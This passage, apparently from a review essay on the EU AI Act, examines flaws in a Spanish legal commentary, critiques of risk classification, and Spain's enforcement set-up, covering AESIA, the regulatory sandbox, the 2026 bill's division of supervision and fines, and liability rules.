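Castilla Barea gives an example in the *Comentarios*. Article 93 lets the Commission ask providers of general-purpose models to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties and the rule on representatives. It omits Article 55, which sets extra duties for systemic risk. She thinks the legislators meant to refer to it. Another clause lets the Commission demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised serious concerns. On a literal reading, a provider whose only breach was failing to report an incident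 could face a fine but not a request to comply under Article 93.

The *Comentarios* have similar faults, probably because the contributors began work on earlier drafts of the Act. Javier Puyol Montero cites Article 73 for the Commission's power to update the documentation rules, though the text of the Act printed a few pages earlier correctly gives Article 97. The commentary on Article 8 lists high-risk uses largely as they appeared in the 2021 proposal. This list exempts credit-scoring systems that small providers build for their own use, which the adopted Act does not. A small lender relying on this list would wrongly conclude that its own system was not high-risk.

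### Is "high risk" too broad?

The same commentary makes the book's most interesting proposal, which is to divide the high-risk level into sublevels with different duties, because the list covers uses with very different consequences. Software that detects cheating in an exam and software that helps decide an asylum claim face the same basic requirements, although a mistake in the second could send someone back to danger. Domínguez Álvarez most likely wrote this commentary, since it shares whole sentences and many turns of phrase with the one he signed on Article 9.

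The Act already makes some distinctions of this kind. Human oversight must be proportionate to a system's risks and autonomy, and at least two people must normally confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Article 6 exempts systems on the list that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, although a credit-scoring system cannot qualify because it profiles people. Formal sublevels would make the differences more predictable, but they would give companies more boundaries to dispute.

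Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, supports risk-based regulation but makes the more basic objection that important parts of the AI Act are not truly risk-based. The high-risk list classifies whole types of use in advance, and Ebers sees little evidence for those classifications. The Commission admitted that robust data on harm from AI was scarce. He would prefer an assessment of each system's actual risk, so sublevels would not satisfy him unless they were based on better evidence.

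Ebers also criticises the Act for not weighing benefits against risks. Some medical AI is more accurate than simpler software but harder to explain. EU law on medical devices allows a manufacturer to argue that the benefit outweighs the risk, and he finds it unclear whether the AI Act does. This is his strongest point, because a rule based only on the harm a system causes can block a tool that would prevent more harm than it causes. The Act requires the Commission to consider benefits when it adds a use to the high-risk list, but only as one factor among many.

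Ebers applies the same reasoning to general-purpose models. He argues that training computation is a poor measure of danger because smaller models can be just as risky, and he attributes the threshold partly to French and German lobbying for Mistral and Aleph Alpha, two European AI companies. The criticism is fair if the threshold is supposed to measure risk. But training computation has an advantage as a first filter, because a provider can estimate it before training ends, when the finished model can't yet be tested.

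Ebers and Barrio Andrés both criticise the definition of an AI system for lacking a threshold for autonomy. Barrio Andrés objects to the resulting uncertainty, while Ebers objects that the definition is too broad, since predictable software can end up with duties meant for machine learning. The 2025 guidelines address Barrio Andrés's objection more than Ebers's, because they clarify the autonomy test by setting the threshold very low.

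Ebers thinks the Commission can fix much of this without a new law. It can issue guidelines, remove uses from the high-risk list, add exemptions and change the computing threshold. It has no power to create sublevels with their own duties, so the proposal in the *Comentarios* would need another amendment by the Parliament and the Council.

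## Enforcement and application in Spain

In his July 2023 paper, Barrio Andrés was most critical of how the law would be enforced. He wrote that the negotiators had discussed the details of enforcement relatively little. The Commission, the Council and Parliament each wanted public supervision, but none had committed to it enough to ensure that it would work. Civil liability was also unsettled. He thought the law's success would depend on a well-designed enforcement structure that fitted in with the other regulators, whatever the EU finally decided to ban.

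He did not say what would count as enough commitment, such as a particular budget, number of inspectors or deadline. Spain is still a good place to test the criticism because it created a specialist agency before the EU adopted the AI Act. He did not apply this test himself, since he was judging drafts and most of the events came later.

### One agency or several

According to Barrio Andrés, Parliament wanted a single public agency in each member state and a larger role for an EU office that would coordinate these agencies. He called this a key change from the other two texts. The contrast was smaller at national level than he suggested, because the Commission's draft also provided for a national supervisory authority. However, that draft let member states divide the work for organisational reasons.

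A single agency is easier for companies to deal with and can build a team of specialists. Separate authorities know their own sectors better, but they may interpret the same rule differently.

The adopted AI Act creates a strong EU AI Office and leaves countries fairly free to organise their own authorities. According to the preamble to Spain's AI bill, Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), each country must designate at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that certify AI systems, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks the systems themselves. The AI Office is part of the Commission, whereas Parliament had wanted an independent EU body. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, so a Spanish regulator could not fine OpenAI for breaching the duties that apply to the model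 behind ChatGPT.

### AESIA

Spain prepared for a single supervisor by setting up a new agency, AESIA. The Spanish cabinet put the agency's statute on a fast track on 13 June 2023, the day before the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act, and approved it on 22 August. *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023), the decree containing the statute, published in Spain's official gazette (BOE), justifies the agency by citing the proposed AI Act's requirement to choose a national supervisory authority.

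Under the statute, AESIA is responsible for inspecting AI systems and penalising breaches of EU law. The agency must also promote AI, for example by supporting innovative projects and running a voluntary certification scheme. Supervision was also to be voluntary until the EU rules applied.

AESIA's independence is limited. The government's digital ministry holds five of the nine seats on its governing board, including the chair, who is the Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence. The board appoints and dismisses the agency's director on the chair's proposal. The statute provides for "technical independence", but the ministry that controls the agency also promotes the Spanish AI companies that the agency is supposed to police.

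### The sandbox and the guides

Spain's regulatory sandbox also came early. A decree of November 2023 set it up to test systems against the proposed AI Act, seven months before the EU adopted the final text. The digital ministry received 44 applications and provisionally selected twelve high-risk systems in April 2025, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025). They included:

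- a credit-scoring system from Dedomena that uses bank transactions
- a tool that ranks applicants on the job site InfoJobs
- facial-recognition video surveillance from Herta Security
- a virtual assistant from Tucuvi that monitors patients by telephone

The companies received training and advice on their legal duties, adapted their systems and then underwent a compliance check. Eleven of the twelve systems had completed the programme when it closed on 12 June 2026, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). The announcement omits what happened to the twelfth and which requirements companies found hardest to meet.

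The most useful product for everyone else was a set of compliance guides. Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (2025) announced two introductory guides and thirteen technical ones, on subjects such as risk management, data governance and cybersecurity. The guides, which come with checklists, are not binding and do not replace the technical standards companies were waiting for, but they gave companies practical guidance less than eight months before the high-risk rules were then due to apply.

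At the closing event the Secretary of State, María González Veracruz, said that regulation "is not a brake on innovation". Barrio Andrés has taken the same view in the legal press. The sandbox is weak evidence for this view, because the participants had free expert advice that most companies will have to pay for. It is also more relevant to compliance than to enforcement, because the participants were volunteers who wanted to follow the rules, and a supervisor's harder job is to find the companies that don't.

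### A law that arrived late

AESIA could not do that job fully without another law. According to the preamble to the Spanish bill, only a law can define infringements, set penalties and give authorities the power to impose them. AESIA's statute is a government decree, so its reference to penalties was not enough.

The AI Act required member states to have their authorities and penalty rules in place by 2 August 2025. In March 2025, esmartcity.es (2025) reported that the Spanish government had approved a first draft of the national law and would use an urgent procedure. The cabinet did not approve the final bill until 26 May 2026. Congress referred it to the economy committee on 8 June and accepted amendments until 30 June. A dossier that the Congreso de los Diputados published in August still lists it as a bill, and its progress since then is unclear.

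The first bans had applied since February 2025, so for at least eighteen months Spain had no national law setting fines for breaking them. Other laws still applied to companies. For example, the Spanish data protection agency, the AEPD, can fine a company under the GDPR if a banned practice also misuses personal data.

The delay supports Barrio Andrés's doubts about commitment, but it shifts some of the blame to Spain. He was criticising the EU institutions, which did set a deadline. Spain missed it even though its law had provided for a specialist agency for almost two years.

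### How the bill divides supervision

The bill abandons the idea of a single supervisor. The AI Act encourages this by generally leaving AI in regulated products to the authorities that already supervise those products and by recognising a role for financial supervisors.

| Authority | Main responsibilities under the bill |
|---|---|
| AESIA | Employment, education, critical infrastructure and most essential services; transparency duties; four of the original eight bans; anything the bill does not assign |
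| AEPD and regional data protection authorities | Most biometric systems outside policing and the courts; migration and border control; the bans on scraping faces and on sorting people by sensitive biometric traits |
| General Council of the Judiciary | AI for the police and the courts; the bans on predicting crime and on live facial recognition by police |
| Bank of Spain and CNMV, the securities regulator | Credit scoring by the firms they supervise |
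| Directorate-General for Insurance and Pension Funds | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| Existing product authorities | AI in products such as machinery and toys |

The companies in the sandbox, for example, would come under different authorities. AESIA would supervise InfoJobs' ranking tool, and the Bank of Spain would supervise Dedomena's credit scorer if a bank used it. The AEPD would normally supervise Herta's facial recognition, but the General Council of the Judiciary would do so if the police used it. Herta might therefore have to satisfy both authorities about the same software.

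The Council's role is the most surprising, because its usual work is to appoint and discipline judges. It is independent of the police, which matters for facial recognition, but it would need technical help to inspect an algorithm. The bill allows AESIA to provide some of that help under an agreement.

"Coordinator" would describe AESIA's role in this system more accurately than "árbitro" (referee), the term used in slides from the prime minister's office (La Moncloa, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA*, 2026). AESIA would chair a joint committee of the authorities, but the committee's decisions would not bind the Council or independent regulators such as the AEPD. An authority would have to ask for another's opinion before making a decision that might affect the other's powers, and the other would have ten working days to reply.

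AESIA would also run a single window for complaints and forward each one to the right authority within ten working days. This would help people who don't know which regulator oversees a credit scorer, for example. Filing a complaint would not make them a party to any penalty proceedings, and the authority could close the case, but it would have to give reasons.

As written, the bill meets Barrio Andrés's demand for a structure that fits in with other regulators. It does less about resources, since it sets no budget or staffing level for the supervisors. It does require them to report on their resources every two years, and it lets AESIA take over from a product authority that says it lacks the means.

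The government would also have six months from the law's entry into force to begin turning AESIA into a more independent body, but no deadline for finishing the reform. The new rules would protect AESIA from outside instructions and limit the grounds for dismissing its managers. AESIA would supervise AI intended to influence elections only once the reform takes effect. The AI Act requires supervisors in that field to be especially independent, so the government appears to accept that AESIA does not yet meet that requirement.

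### Fines and warnings

The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública says in *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026) that penalties under the bill can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover in the most serious cases. This matches the AI Act's maximum for banned practices, but the bill is more lenient than the Act for many other breaches.

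| Breach | AI Act maximum | Spanish bill | Company with €2bn turnover: AI Act / bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35m or 7% | €35m or 7% | €140m / €140m |
| Selling a high-risk system that fails the requirements | €15m or 3% | €7.5m or 1% | €60m / €20m |
| Giving authorities misleading information | €7.5m or 1% | €7.5m or 1% | €20m / €20m |
| Giving authorities incomplete information | €7.5m or 1% | €0.5m or 0.5% | €20m / €10m |

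The second row matters most because it covers the core of the AI Act. A large company that sold a defective credit scorer could be fined up to a third of the EU maximum. Admitting responsibility and paying early would each take 25% off the fine, so doing both would halve it. Failing to report a serious incident would carry a higher maximum, €15 million or 3% of turnover, because the government thinks this failure prevents supervisors from limiting the damage.

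The preamble says these limits are consistent with the AI Act. They don't exceed the Act's own, but the Act says such breaches "shall be subject to" fines of up to €15 million or 3%. A court could read this as a ceiling that countries may lower or as a maximum that they must make available.

Public bodies would not pay fines. The AI Act lets each country decide whether to fine them, and the bill instead provides for a warning and an order to correct the breach, with possible disciplinary action against the officials involved. A police force that unlawfully scanned a crowd for faces would therefore receive a warning. One argument for this approach is that a fine would only move money from one public account to another. But the state runs some of the riskiest systems on the list, and Barrio Andrés's example of an algorithm that harmed people, the Arkansas care programme, was a public one.

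The bill's transparency rules are meant to compensate for this. State bodies would have to appoint an AI officer and contribute to an inventory of the AI systems they use in administrative procedures, including those that are not high-risk. The inventory only has to identify the companies and bodies involved and the type of system, and areas such as defence and fraud detection are exempt. A separate clause would keep the tax authority's AI for preventing fraud secret from taxpayers and from "bodies outside" tax administration. Read literally, that could include AESIA. Certifying systems before purchase, as Barrio Andrés recommended in 2020, would protect people better than an inventory.

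The published bill's list of infringements covers only the original eight bans. It leaves out the new EU ban on sexual deepfakes, which negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 and which the ministry says Spain initiated. AESIA would supervise any new ban by default, but it could not fine anyone for breaching one until Congress added the infringement.

### More time for high-risk systems

The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules by 16 to 24 months. As a result, the sandbox companies finished their preparations well before the new dates, and Spain gained time to pass its law before the supervisors' largest task begins. The delay does not help with the bans or the transparency duties that already apply.

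The postponement is better evidence for Barrio Andrés's criticism than Spain's late bill, because it affects the whole EU. Missing standards and support tools caused the postponement, and these are the kind of practical detail he thought the negotiators had neglected.

### Who pays for the damage?

Fines go to the state, so someone harmed by an AI system needs a separate route to compensation. In 2023 Barrio Andrés expected two directives to complement the AI Act, one on AI liability and one revising the 1985 rules on defective products.

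The first, which the Commission later abandoned, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. This would have helped claimants who struggle to prove why a system went wrong because they cannot see how it works.

The EU adopted the second directive in October 2024. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective AI-controlled machine will be able to claim from the manufacturer without proving fault. The directive covers harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the loss someone suffers when a biased credit-scoring system wrongly refuses them a loan. That person must still rely mainly on national law and the GDPR's right to compensation, without the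 help with evidence that the abandoned directive would have provided.
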